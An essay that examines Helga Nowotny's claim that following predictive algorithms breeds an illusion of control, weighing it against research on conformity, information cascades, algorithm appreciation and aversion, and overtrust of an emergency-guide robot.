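# Automation Bias and the Illusion of Control in Following Algorithmic Predictions

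## The argument that predictions give a false sense of control

Automation bias is relying on a computer system's output instead of seeking and weighing other available information. People are prone to it with forecasts because they can seldom check a forecast before they have to act. Suppose a man sends off a DNA sample and is told that he has a 30 per cent chance of heart disease by the age of seventy. He cannot see the data or the calculation behind the figure, and nothing in his own experience helps him judge it. He changes his diet and books a scan. He may also feel better for having the number, even though it is bad news.

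The sociologist Helga Nowotny built an argument around that last reaction in her 2020 Wittrock Lecture and later in *In AI We Trust* (2021). She argues that following such predictions makes people feel in control of the future while leaving them with less say in it. Her argument concerns predictive systems, meaning algorithms that forecast an event or a person's behaviour, or that recommend an action based on a forecast. She approaches the subject through sociology and the history of ideas, but much of her argument consists of psychological claims about how people behave under threat, when they stop checking a machine, and what makes them feel in control. Psychologists and human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have run experiments on questions like these for decades.

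### What a forecast can tell one person

The man's 30 per cent means that of every hundred people with results like his, about thirty would develop the disease. Whether or not he develops it, his outcome will not show that the figure was wrong. A customer cannot test the figure, because that requires gathering many people who received the same one and counting how many fell ill, as a research group could.

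In *Helga Nowotny in Conversation with Elena Esposito* (Nowotny and Esposito, 2022), Esposito, also a sociologist, observes that a probability measures what people do not know. Nowotny goes further and says, "Probabilities never can tell you anything about one individual." Taken literally, that is too strong, since a 30 per cent chance is a reason to book a scan and a 0.1 per cent chance probably is not. But the number does not show which group the man will fall into, and Nowotny complains that people lose sight of this. Doctors often do not know how to explain a probability, and their patients go home shattered. Nowotny (2021), in an essay also titled *In AI We Trust*, describes people who hear of a disease risk and come to believe that the disease will occur.

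A second difficulty is that a system can produce a percentage under either risk or uncertainty, and the two percentages look alike on the screen. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and have grounds for putting a probability on each, as with a roulette wheel. Under uncertainty they lack those grounds, and may not even know what the outcomes are. In an interview with The Spectator Australia, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer gave human behaviour as an example of uncertainty, along with viruses, because they mutate. Nowotny calls pandemics "known unknowns" because people expect another one but cannot say when or where. Predictive systems extrapolate from past data, so they do best where the future resembles the past.

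### Nowotny's paradox

Nowotny is professor emerita of science and technology studies at ETH Zurich and a former president of the European Research Council. Much of her earlier work dealt with how societies experience time and live with uncertainty, and her argument about prediction combines the two subjects.

The argument starts from the claim that people collect forecasts because they want some control over a future too complex to foresee. A predictive system satisfies this wish by laying out a path ahead. According to Nowotny, the content of the forecast hardly matters: "even in cases when the forecast is negative, we feel relieved", because at least the suspense is over. Nowotny also conjectures, in the form of a question, that people find forecasts persuasive because the forecasts arrive as personal messages, whereas they find "the digital system" as a whole impersonal and distrust it.

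*On our power to fulfil the prophecies of predictive algorithms*, Nowotny's overview of the book for a network of life scientists, gives a further reason. Calculation makes the output seem objective, and even experts often cannot tell what goes on inside the system. People therefore credit it with more knowledge than it has, and believe it knows them better than they know themselves. They then adjust their behaviour to what they expect, which helps to bring it about. Nowotny calls this power of a prediction performativity. The paradox is that people use AI to gain control over the future, while its power to make them act as predicted "reduces our agency over the future", that is, our capacity to choose and act for ourselves.

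Nowotny argues that for most of history, people believed gods or fate determined the future. The idea of an open future, one that people can partly shape, is only a few centuries old, and Nowotny counts it among humanity's greatest social inventions. People who treat a forecast as settled give up some of that openness because they stop imagining how things might go otherwise.

Nowotny takes a more exact version of the comparison with fate from Esposito, who finds the procedures of predictive algorithms very close to those of divination. Diviners in ancient China heated turtle shells, or the shoulder blades of sheep or cattle, over a fire and read the supplicant's future from the cracks. At Delphi the priestess of Apollo gave her answers in a trance. Predictive algorithms resemble these oracles mainly in addressing an individual, whereas classical statistics describes averages and groups.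 This helps to explain why people forget that the prediction is a probability, since an answer to "what will happen to me?" sounds much more like a destiny than a frequency. The comparison has no bearing on accuracy. Researchers can score a disease-risk model against what later happened to the patients, and there is no reason to think that cracks in a turtle shell would pass the same test. Esposito tells Nowotny that algorithms work with data about individuals, but that this does not make their predictions right.

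Nowotny took up the theme again in a lecture in October 2025. IIASA's announcement of the lecture, *Future requires wisdom*, compares a world where the future belonged to the gods with one where people entrust it to predictive algorithms.

In the introduction to the book, Nowotny makes two concessions that complicate this argument. First, predictions can "at least partly, give us back some control of the future". A family that leaves town after a storm warning has real influence over what happens to it, so its sense of control is not an illusion. The argument needs a way to distinguish that family from people whose sense of control is false, and Nowotny does not supply one in the introduction. Second, people often ignore predictions. Epidemiologists had long warned of a pandemic, yet governments were unprepared when COVID-19 came. Nowotny grants that forecasts may "fall on fallow ground"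 as easily as they may lead people to follow them blindly, but leaves open the question of when people believe a forecast and when they discard it.

### The argument in six premises

The argument in the Wittrock Lecture relies a good deal on Nowotny's remark that people "orient themselves towards what others do, especially in unexpected or threatening occasions". Nowotny called this well known and cited no experiment for it.

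Nowotny (2022) repeats the remark in the introduction to the book, cited here in its Spanish edition, *La fe en la inteligencia artificial*, and adds that the tendency increases the power of predictive algorithms and magnifies the illusion of control, and that people lose the capacity for critical thought. In Nowotny's image, they end up trusting the autopilot while flying blind through fog. The image fits the argument poorly, because fog is where pilots can rely least on their own eyes and most need their instruments. Nowotny again cites no experiment. The introduction does add theory, but it supports a different part of the argument. Nowotny draws on the philosophers J. L. Austin and Judith Butler on how words can bring about what they describe, and on the sociologist Robert K. Merton, one of Nowotny's teachers, on the self-fulfilling prophecy, a prediction that comes true because people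 act on it.

Nowotny does not set the argument out as a list. The following numbering is a reconstruction.

1. Under uncertainty and threat, people follow others.
2. They extend this tendency to predictive systems and follow those as well.
3. Once they follow a system, they stop checking its output.
4. Following it feels like control over what will happen.
5. Predictions change behaviour and so confirm themselves.
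6. People's critical judgement weakens.

The conclusion is that people have less agency over the future while feeling that they have more. It depends on some premises more than others. If people stop checking the forecast and change their behaviour to fit it, they lose agency even if they started using the system for convenience rather than in response to threat. Premise 1 offers a motive for following the forecast, and premise 4 explains why people would not notice the loss.

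The step from premise 1 to premise 2 is easy to miss and has the least support. A neighbour running out of a building is evidence of a fire, because the neighbour may have seen smoke and their own life is at risk. A predictive system has nothing at risk and may have no data about the building. People might plausibly still treat its output as a kind of collective opinion, particularly when it recommends what similar customers chose, but findings about crowds do not establish that they do. The further idea that threat itself makes people trust predictive systems more needs separate evidence. The ignored pandemic warnings seem to count against it, but they are not a clear counterexample, since most people heard them before they felt any danger.

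Premise 4 conflates the illusion of control with relief at a bad forecast. The psychologist Ellen Langer defined the illusion of control in 1975 as an expectation of personal success higher than the objective odds warrant. A patient can be glad to have a diagnosis at last without thinking she can change it. In the foreword to the German edition, *Die KI sei mit euch*, Nowotny uses "illusion of control" differently, writing that every technology tempts people to believe they have the technology itself under control. An operator can believe that about a machine and have no illusions about the future. An experiment that demonstrated one of these states would not prove the others.

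The man with the DNA test is a counterexample to premise 5. If his new diet works, acting on the forecast makes it less likely to come true. Nowotny mentions people who change their lifestyle after a health forecast but does not say that such changes can make the forecast wrong. Premise 5 therefore holds for only some predictions. Where it holds, the result is hard to detect because, as King and Mertens note, self-fulfilling prophecies "prompt no error signals".

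Astrid Mager, a technology researcher at the Austrian Academy of Sciences, offers a better case for the premise in *Das Dilemma mit der Zukunft* (2023), her review of the book. Austria's public employment service had an algorithm that sorted job-seekers into three groups, each with different support. Mager reports that the sorting led to discrimination against women and people with health impairments, among others. If a poor score brings less help, and less help means a longer search, the score helps to make itself true. The job-seeker's beliefs play no part in this, because it is the employment service that acts on the score, so the prediction can confirm itself even if the job-seeker has no illusion of control.

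### From "wisdom" to calibrated reliance

Neither Mager nor Noreen Herzfeld disputes the book's psychological claims, but both criticize its remedy. Nowotny's answer to the paradox is wisdom, by which she means using predictive systems while staying aware of their limits and keeping the future open. Mager, who finds the book persuasive on the whole, wonders whether such wisdom would extend to radical measures on climate, global inequality and exploitation. Herzfeld is more critical in her review, *In AI We Trust*. Nowotny wants AI research to embrace ambiguity and draw on the humanities and cultural heritage, which Herzfeld calls reasonable, even vital, but vague. She asks how a program could embrace ambiguity and stay useful, and whose heritage it should draw on. She adds that Nowotny dismisses ethics by checklist without offering much of an alternative, and that the final chapter returns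 to the main thesis only in its last few pages.

Research on how people use automation offers a more definite target than wisdom, and it starts by distinguishing trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will perform well, while reliance is acting on the system's output, whatever one thinks of it. A clerk may distrust a risk score but follow it because the rules require it, and a driver may trust a navigation app but ignore it out of habit. The title of Nowotny's book is about trust, but premises 3 and 5 are about reliance, since a prediction changes events only through what people do. A survey in which people say they trust AI is therefore weak evidence for either premise. Trust also fits awkwardly with premise 4. *The Elephant in the Room*, part of an open textbook, describes trust as accepting that some things are outside one's control, so someone who trusts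 a system in that sense has no illusion of control.

Heavy reliance is not a fault in itself. Suppose a system makes 100 forecasts. Eighty are routine, and it gets 76 of them right. Twenty are unusual, and it gets 12 right. A person working alone gets 75% of each kind right. Following the system every time gives 88 correct answers, and ignoring it gives 75. Following it on the routine cases and using one's own judgement on the unusual ones gives 91. This last policy is called calibrated reliance, which means following a system where it is likely to be right and checking or overruling it where it is not. Gigerenzer argues for something similar in Behavioral Scientist's *Staying Smart in a Smart World*, which rejects both oblivious trust in technology and anxious mistrust of it. Nowotny also comes close to this view in saying that it is sometimes crucial to switch off the autopilot.

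On these numbers, most of the benefit comes from following the predictions, and the last three correct answers depend on knowing which cases are unusual. The man with the DNA test has no way to know whether his case is one of them.

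## Following other people under uncertainty and threat

Premise 1 combines two claims: that people follow others when they are unsure what is true or what to do, and that danger makes them follow more. Psychologists have tested the first since the 1930s. Far fewer experiments have tested the second, and their results are mixed.

In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons people follow each other, which they called informational and normative influence. Informational influence is following others because one takes their behaviour as evidence of what is true or wise, as when a traveller follows the crowd to find the station exit. Normative influence is following them to gain approval or avoid disapproval, which is probably why a guest praises the soup after everyone else has praised it. Nowotny's argument depends mainly on informational influence, since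 people may take an app's forecast as evidence but don't risk their friends' disapproval by ignoring it.

### Sherif's light and Asch's lines

In a completely dark room, a small, stationary light appears to drift because the viewer has nothing to compare its position with. Muzafer Sherif, a social psychologist, used this illusion in 1935 to study judgement when nobody can know the answer. He asked people to estimate how far the light had moved, a hundred times in a session. People tested alone each settled on their own range of estimates, and these ranges differed considerably. When Sherif then had people call out their estimates in groups of two or three, the estimates within each group converged. Those who later judged the light alone kept to their group's range even though nobody was there to hear them, so politeness is unlikely to explain the result.

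In experiments published between 1951 and 1956, Solomon Asch tested whether people follow others even when the right answer is plain. A student had to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Most or all of the others in the group answered aloud first, and they were confederates, people who posed as participants but worked for Asch. On 12 of the 18 trials, the confederates all gave the same wrong answer. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that Asch's 123 students gave wrong answers on 36.8% of those trials. *Conformity*, an open textbook chapter by Adetula, Adetula and colleagues, gives 32%. When the confederates answered correctly, the students were right 99% of the time.

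On either figure, the average student was right on more than six in ten of the trials where everyone else was wrong. Three students in four gave in at least once. When Asch added a confederate who gave the right answer, conformity fell to 5%. An ally gives the student both a reason to trust their own eyes and company in disagreeing, so the drop does not show which kind of influence had caused the conformity. Probably both did. According to Adetula and colleagues, some students came to doubt their own judgement and others wanted to avoid rejection.

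Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment at the University of Bern in 2021 with 210 students, each of whom sat with five confederates. The confederates gave wrong answers on six of ten tasks, and the students followed them 33% of the time. That is close to Asch's result and somewhat above the 25% average that Rod Bond and Peter Smith calculated in 1996 from 44 close replications. In a Bosnian replication listed in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, 59% of participants gave in at least once, and they conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group. Most of this research used students who sat among strangers, so it is a weaker guide to how older people, or people among friends, behave.

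Franzen and Mader also paid half of their students one Swiss franc for each line they matched correctly. Errors in this group fell to 25%. If such a small sum lowers the error rate, some of the unpaid students must have seen the right answer but not given it, which is normative influence. The remaining errors could come from real doubt, or from embarrassment that one franc was too little to overcome.

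Payment can increase conformity when the task is hard. Franzen and Mader describe a 1996 experiment in which Robert Baron and colleagues had 90 people identify figures they had seen, alongside two confederates who gave wrong answers. Offering $20 to the best performers cut conformity by about half, to 15%, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. In an online study by Syon Bhanot and Charles Williamson, 391 people answered trivia questions with the most popular answer shown, and they chose that answer more often when they were paid for being correct. Informational influence predicts this pattern, because people who badly want to be right but cannot work out the answer themselves have good reason to look at what others chose. However, Franzen and Mader consider the research on payment inconclusive, partly because Baron's groups were small.

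The Bern students then answered five political questions aloud, again after most of the confederates. When the confederates said that Swiss trade unions should have more power, 72% of the students agreed, compared with 29% when the confederates said the opposite. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points. Some of this gap may come from students who hid their real opinion. Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, associate Asch's work with such public compliance and Sherif's with private acceptance. Sherif's dark-room experiment, though it had only a few dozen participants, is therefore better evidence for premise 1 than Asch's more famous result.

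### When copying is the rational choice

Following others can be reasonable. Suppose a mountain trail forks into a north path and a south path, and a storm has blocked the south one. Walkers reach the fork one at a time, and each initially thinks the two paths are equally likely to be open. Each also has a private signal, such as a half-remembered map or a farmer's remark, and each signal is independently right two times in three. Walkers can see which path earlier walkers took, but not their signals.

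The first walker has only her own signal and follows it. The second walker can work out her signal from her choice. If his own signal agrees with hers, he goes the same way. If it disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced, and he follows his own signal, as undecided people are assumed to do in this example. Either way, his choice matches his signal, so the first two choices reveal both signals.

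Now suppose both went north and the third walker's signal points south. She knows of two signals for north and one for south. All are equally reliable, so the south signal cancels one north signal, leaving one that is right two times in three. She should go north despite her own signal. She would also have gone north if her signal had pointed north, so the fourth walker learns nothing about her signal from her choice. He is in the same position she was in and should copy too, as should everyone after him. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch analysed such sequences in 1992 and called them information cascades. In a cascade, people rationally ignore their own evidence and copy those before them.

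A cascade can lead everyone down the blocked path. The first two signals are both right with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases the two walkers split up, their choices cancel out, and the third walker starts afresh as if she were the first. The chance that a cascade is wrong is therefore the chance of two wrong signals divided by the chance of two matching ones:

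(1/9) ÷ (4/9 + 1/9) = 1/5

One cascade in five is wrong, and cascades start quickly. The chance that five pairs in a row split is (4/9)⁵, or less than 2%, so a cascade has almost certainly started by the time ten people have chosen.

Each walker in a cascade still gains by copying, since the crowd is right 80% of the time and a lone signal only 67%. But the group does worse than it could, because all but the first few signals go unused. If 101 walkers compared signals and voted, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time. The hundredth walker in a cascade sees 99 people's choices, most of them for the same path, and could easily mistake them for overwhelming evidence, though they contain no more information than two matching signals.

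For the same reason, a little new information can break a cascade. If the third walker goes north but calls back that her own signal pointed south, a fourth walker whose signal also points south can count two signals in each direction, so he follows his own.

In the example, uncertainty and being able to see some of what others did are enough to lead people to follow them, without fear, a wish to fit in or a failure of critical thought. The example also suggests that a person in doubt should want to know how many members of a crowd decided for themselves.

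### The smoke-filled room

The walkers began with some real information, but in 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley studied people who took their cue from others who had none. A psychology textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, describes the experiment. Students filled in a questionnaire in a small room while the experimenters let in white smoke through a wall vent and watched through a one-way mirror. The smoke thickened until it filled the room.

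Three quarters of the students who sat alone reported the smoke within six minutes. When students sat with two confederates who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and carried on writing, only one of ten reported it. Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room* quotes Latané and Darley's account of the other nine, who "coughed, rubbed their eyes, and opened the window" but stayed where they were.

Latané and Darley also ran groups of three students with no confederates, and somebody reported the smoke in only 38% of them. If each student had been as likely to report it as the students who sat alone, somebody would have done so in about 98% of groups. Nobody had told these students to look calm, but each probably kept a straight face while trying to work out what was going on, and saw the other two doing the same. Each would then have taken the others' calm as evidence that the smoke was harmless,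 even though the others did not know whether it was.

The textbook also suggests that people may pay less attention to their surroundings when they are with others, and that they may count on someone else to deal with the problem. Inattention does not explain the behavior of the nine students who were waving fumes out of their faces. Counting on someone else is harder to rule out, because either of the other two people in the room could have gone for help. The samples were small, with ten students in the confederate condition and eight groups of three, but the difference between 75% and 10% is too large to dismiss as chance.

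People who follow others under threat, as in Nowotny's premise, may do nothing as well as hurry after each other. In Latané and Darley's smoke-filled room experiment, students took their lead from others and did nothing about a possible danger. People may ignore public warnings for a similar reason when their neighbours carry on as usual. However, the experiment cannot show whether danger made the students more inclined to follow, because Latané and Darley did not compare the smoke with a harmless event.

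### Uncertainty and surprise without danger

Smoke coming out of a wall causes uncertainty, surprise and threat at once, but the three do not always occur together. A hard quiz question leaves people uncertain without surprising or endangering them. A patient on the morning of a planned operation faces an expected danger and knows where to go. Nowotny mentions surprise and threat together, and experiments often mix the two as well.

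There is strong evidence that uncertainty leads people to follow others. Sherif's participants had no reason to be afraid or startled, but they still adopted each other's estimates. The cascade example shows why following others can make sense.

Surprise has been studied much less, and it may at first make people less likely to follow others. Van den Bos, Lind and colleagues (2015), in *Reminders of behavioral disinhibition increase public conformity in the Asch paradigm*, argue that people in a confusing situation hold back until they have worked out what is happening and how to behave. Asch's experiment creates such a situation, because the others in the room suddenly start giving wrong answers to easy questions. If participants are holding back, they may be suppressing an urge to go along with their peers, so weakening their inhibitions should make them conform more.

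To test this, the researchers asked some students at Utrecht University to write about a time when they had acted without inhibitions, while others wrote about using public transport. The students then judged lines alongside confederates who gave wrong answers. Those who had recalled acting without inhibitions conformed more in both experiments that used Asch's method. This finding fits poorly with the idea that surprised people simply follow those around them. The evidence about surprise is indirect, though, because the researchers varied how inhibited people were while the situation was equally baffling for everyone. A direct test would present the same event to people who expected it and people who did not.

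### Experiments on threat

In *Going Along Versus Going Alone*, Griskevicius, Goldstein and colleagues (2006) tested whether fear for one's safety increases conformity. In their first experiment, with 237 students, some read a story in which they were alone in a house at night, heard noises outside and realized that someone had come in. The story ended as the intruder was about to enter the bedroom. Others read about getting ready for a concert, or read nothing. Each student then entered a chat room, saw ratings of an artistic image that supposedly came from three other students, and rated how interesting the image was. The researchers had made up the other students' ratings, which were either all high or all low.

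The students who had imagined the intruder moved closer to the group's rating than the comparison students did, whether the group liked the image or not. The effect was statistically significant (p = 0.03) but small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in conformity. It is also weak evidence on whether frightened people look to others for guidance, because three strangers' opinions of an image could not help the students deal with an intruder, and the students expected to meet the group face to face afterwards. Griskevicius and colleagues suggest that people in danger want company or want to avoid standing out, and both motives are closer to normative than to informational influence.

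Damian Murray and Mark Schaller suspected that the kind of danger people face affects how readily they follow others. For most of history people could not see what caused infection, and following local customs about food and hygiene was one of their few defences. In their *Threat(s) and Conformity Deconstructed* (2012), 217 students talked for a few minutes about a time they had felt vulnerable to germs, a time they had feared for their physical safety, or what they had done the day before. Later each student voted on a change to the university's grading scale by dropping a penny into one of two clear cups, one already holding 25 pennies and the other 3.

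Of the students who had talked about germs, 67% chose the fuller cup, compared with 53% of those who had talked about physical danger and 42% of those who had talked about a neutral topic, the previous day. Murray and Schaller varied which answer appeared popular, so students who ignored the pennies would have chosen the fuller cup about half the time. By that standard, only the germ group clearly followed the majority. It differed reliably from the neutral group (p = 0.003) but not quite from the physical-danger group (p = 0.07).

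The difference between physical danger and the neutral condition was not statistically significant, which Murray and Schaller describe as a failure to replicate the 2006 result. They add that recalling a past fright may be less potent than the procedures in earlier experiments. The failure is not strong evidence against the 2006 result, because with groups of 74 and 61 people, a gap of 11 points is compatible with both no effect and a gap of more than 20 points. In all three groups, the experimenter who handed over the penny knew which topic the student had discussed and could have unintentionally influenced the vote.

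*Crisis conformity as affiliation defense under mortality salience* (2025) reports much larger effects, from four experiments by researchers in China. In one, 136 young people imagined either an ordinary shopping trip or a fire breaking out while they shopped, then rated on a seven-point scale how likely they were to do what others did. The average rating was 4.71 for the fire and 2.94 for ordinary shopping, a difference of 1.38 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

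The experiment confounds threat with uncertainty, since people in a pilot study rated the fire as both more dangerous and much more uncertain. Following others is also more useful in a fire, because they may know where the exit is, whereas a shopper has little to gain from buying what everyone else buys. The researchers improved the comparison in another experiment, in which 107 people read about either the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake or the 2008 financial crisis. Readers considered the two crises about equally severe, but the earthquake more threatening to life. Those who read about the earthquake expressed more willingness to conform, by 0.82 standard deviations. The researchers did not check whether the two events seemed equally uncertain.

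The two remaining experiments concerned motives. Forty people imagined escaping from a burning shopping centre, once alone and once with a companion to talk to. With a companion, they were less willing to change their route to match the majority's. In the last experiment, people who imagined running with the crowd expected to feel less afraid and less worried about dying than when they imagined running the other way. The researchers conclude that people in mortal danger conform partly for comfort, which is closer to the relief Nowotny describes than to a sense of control.

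All four experiments asked people how they would act or feel in a scene they had imagined or read about. None recorded what people actually did, and people are not always good at predicting their behaviour in a fire. The results support the idea that people *expect* to follow others when their lives are at risk, but do not show that they do.

Nowotny's argument is more about a future that people feel unable to influence than about fires and burglars. A psychological theory of that situation holds that people who feel they have little control over their lives can regain a sense of control by acting as members of a capable group, and should therefore follow the group's norms more closely. In *Norm vigilance in reaction to control threat*, Czepluch, Jugert and Fritsche (2026) used this theory to predict that such people would also pay closer attention to what the norms are. The results did not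 support the hypothesis, and the paper is a file-drawer report, a format for publishing such results when they would otherwise stay unpublished.

In each of five studies, German students wrote about two things in their lives that they could not influence, or about two that they could. As intended, the first group reported having less control. But across four studies the researchers found no convincing evidence that a loss of control improved students' attention to or memory for the group's norms, and in the fifth it did not lead students to exaggerate those norms.

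Three of the studies also measured conformity, and a loss of control did not reliably increase it in any of them. In one, students read betting odds that made other Germans seem either hopeful or gloomy about the national team's chances at the 2016 European football championship, and then gave their own forecast. Those who had written about a lack of control moved slightly further towards the supposed German view, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance. The largest study, with 304 left-leaning students and the topic of public access to data, showed no sign of an effect.

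These null results should be interpreted with some caution. If the true effect in the football study was as small as the one observed, a study of that size would have detected it only about one time in six. Czepluch and colleagues measured conformity after the memory tasks, and those tasks may have put students in an analytical frame of mind. However, the earlier experiments that found more conformity after a threat to control mostly reported small effects.

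Research on reminders of death has similar problems. Czepluch and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis of 64 studies in which such reminders made people follow more closely whatever norm was on their minds. The effect was small to medium, and it shrank when the analysts corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. A threat of disease or death may well make people somewhat more inclined to follow others, but the evidence that losing control does so is weak.

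## Following algorithms when a task is hard, urgent or dangerous

The people in Sherif's dark room and at Asch's table had only each other to follow. According to Premise 2, people follow predictive systems in the same way, and the rest of Nowotny's argument depends on this. A good test would offer people advice from both a machine and other humans, and vary how hard, urgent or dangerous the situation is. Researchers have run careful tests that vary difficulty, but their experiments on danger are harder to interpret.

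### Advice from an algorithm and from a crowd

*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports three online experiments with about 1,500 people in total. Participants estimated how many people were in a photograph, received advice, and then gave a second estimate. The advice was labelled as coming either from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first two experiments the advice was always the correct number, so only the label differed. Each participant saw five hard photographs and five easy ones, with crowds of between 15 and 5,000 people. The researchers preregistered all three experiments, publicly recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

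They measured how far people moved towards the advice with a quantity called weight on advice:

weight on advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Suppose a woman first guesses 200 people, reads advice of 400 and settles on 300. She has moved halfway to the advice, so her weight on advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if she had kept her first guess and 1 if she had adopted the advice.

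In the first experiment, people looking at easy photographs gave the algorithm's advice 0.11 more weight than the crowd's. On hard photographs, the difference was 0.036 larger. The woman in the example would therefore move her estimate about 22 people closer to the advice if it came from an algorithm, and another 7 if the photograph was also hard. The additional effect of hard photographs is small and only just reached statistical significance in each experiment, but it was almost the same size in all three (0.036, 0.038 and 0.037), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The preference for the algorithm on easy photographs was less stable. In the second experiment, where every participant received both kinds of advice, it was too small to distinguish from zero.

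Difficulty had a much larger effect that did not depend on the algorithm. In the first experiment, people gave the crowd's advice 0.13 more weight when the photograph was hard, and the algorithm's about 0.17 more. So people who find a task hard mainly become more willing to take advice from anyone, and slightly more so if it comes from an algorithm. This supports premise 2, but does not show that people follow an algorithm *because* they follow crowds, since they could reasonably expect software to count the people in a photograph better than strangers do.

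In the third experiment, half of the advice participants saw was wrong, giving a number twice as large as the true one. They gave this advice less weight than the correct advice, and the drop was larger when it came from the algorithm (more than 0.14) than when it came from the crowd (0.11). They were evidently still comparing the advice with the photograph in front of them. Someone reading a forecast can't make that comparison, because the outcome hasn't happened yet.

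### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is preferring human judgement to an algorithm that performs at least as well. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey documented it in 2015 in people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes. Algorithm appreciation is the opposite pattern, giving more weight to advice because it comes from an algorithm. Bogert and colleagues found appreciation but acknowledge that earlier experiments on task difficulty gave different results. In one, difficulty did not affect people's preference for algorithms, and in another, people relied on algorithms less as the task became harder.

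Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti argued in 2020 that people reject algorithms most in domains that are inherently unpredictable. In their experiments, people were less likely to use even the best possible algorithm when outcomes were more uncertain. Dietvorst and Bharti attribute this to diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one matters more to people than an equal difference between two bad forecasts.

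Suppose an algorithm's forecasts are always wrong by 10 units, while a human forecaster is exactly right half the time and wrong by 30 units the other half. The algorithm is better on average, with an error of 10 units compared with the human's 15. But if a customer's disappointment equals the square root of the error, her disappointment is always √10, or about 3.2, with the algorithm, while with the human it averages half of √30, or about 2.7. She chooses the human because the human has a chance of being exactly right.

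This is a problem for premise 2, because people would then turn away from algorithms in the same situations where Nowotny expects them to follow. The two sets of results may be compatible, though, because a task can be hard in different ways. Counting 5,000 people in a photograph is hard for a person, but it has a definite answer that a computer might well find. Predicting next year's house prices is hard for both people and computers. Nowotny's argument is about the future, so the experiments on unpredictable outcomes are more relevant to it than the ones on counting.

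Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, surveys experiments in economics, mostly from 2020 onwards, and concludes that people have no general aversion to algorithms or preference for them. How much they rely on an algorithm depends on the task, their incentives and who will be held responsible. The survey includes clear cases of people relying on algorithms too much and too little. Chevrier and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow poor advice from an algorithm than from a human, and earned less as a result. Ivanova-Stenzel found that people underused AI agents that were demonstrably better than themselves, but they also underused superior human agents. Some apparent aversion to algorithms may therefore be reluctance to delegate decisions at all. That would fit with people being more willing to use an imperfect forecast if they can adjust it.

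Another experiment in the survey helps separate the effect of working with a machine from the effect of working with a competent partner. Bayer and Renou gave people a reasoning task to complete with a partner. People did better with another ordinary person on simple versions and with an AI on difficult ones. They also did better with a human expert on the difficult versions, so the benefit came from knowing that the partner would reason correctly. If people see an algorithm this way, they treat it more like a specialist than a crowd, and findings about crowds are a poor guide to when they will follow it.

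The survey also covers urgency. Jung and Seiter found in 2021 that time pressure made participants less confident in their own forecasts and more willing to use an algorithm's. This is fairly good evidence for part of premise 2, since it concerns forecasts and the researchers varied the time pressure directly. However, the likely mechanism is self-doubt rather than fear. People short of time might rely on a human adviser for the same reason, and it isn't a mistake to rely on an algorithm that is good.

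### The robot in the smoke

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known experiment on following a machine in danger. The researchers tested whether people in a building that seemed to be on fire would follow a robot that had already performed badly. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes the procedure. Volunteers, most of them students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they were to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. They did not know that the experiment was about emergencies. A hidden researcher controlled the robot and, for some volunteers, made it enter the wrong room and circle twice on the way.

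While each volunteer sat behind a closed door, the team filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteer opened the door and saw smoke and the robot, now lit in red, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had come in through had exit signs over it.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, even though half of them had watched it perform poorly minutes earlier. The team then tested more serious failures on a few more people. In some cases the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter announced that it had broken down, and in others it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. According to Robinette's count in R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), 37 of all 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it, and three left through the marked exit.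 So 11 of the 16 people in the smaller studies followed it.

The sample was small, but all 13 people followed a robot they had seen get lost. If only 80% of people would do so, the chance of this result would be about one in twenty, so the true rate in this setting is probably higher. Their reasons for following the robot are much less clear.

The experiment does not show that danger made people follow the robot, because every volunteer encountered smoke. Volunteers had also followed the robot to the conference room, some of them in circles, before there was any sign of a fire. Georgia Tech contrasts the result with earlier simulations in which people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. But those simulations took place on a screen and had no realistic emergency, so either difference could explain the different results.

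Obedience to the experimenters, who had asked the volunteers to follow this robot, is a serious alternative explanation. The robot's label also gave it an official role in emergencies, and the researchers suggest it may have become an "authority figure". Volunteers could also have assumed that the building's managers had put it there and that it had information about which exits were safe. The familiar way out led through a smoky hallway, which made the robot's route look more sensible than it may seem in hindsight.

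The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers as calling the overtrust "preliminary evidence" that robots working with people in danger must either never fail or make it plain when they are malfunctioning. The experiment had no human rescuer, so it doesn't support the headline's claim that people trust robots more than humans. The volunteers might have followed a student in a yellow vest or an illuminated arrow just as readily.

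### More danger, and a crowd going the other way

*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) came closer to comparing more danger with less. People recruited online had to find their way out of an on-screen maze, and chose beforehand whether to have a robot guide them. In one experiment, 106 people stood to lose a one-dollar bonus if they were slow. In the other, 129 people read that there was an emergency and that they would survive only if they got out within 60 seconds.

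At the start, 85% of people chose the robot when money was at stake, but only 70% did when their simulated lives were. Many of those who refused in the emergency said they would not trust a machine with their survival. After the robot took a long detour or never reached the exit, 42 of 60 people chose it again when money was at stake, compared with 31 of 60 when survival was.

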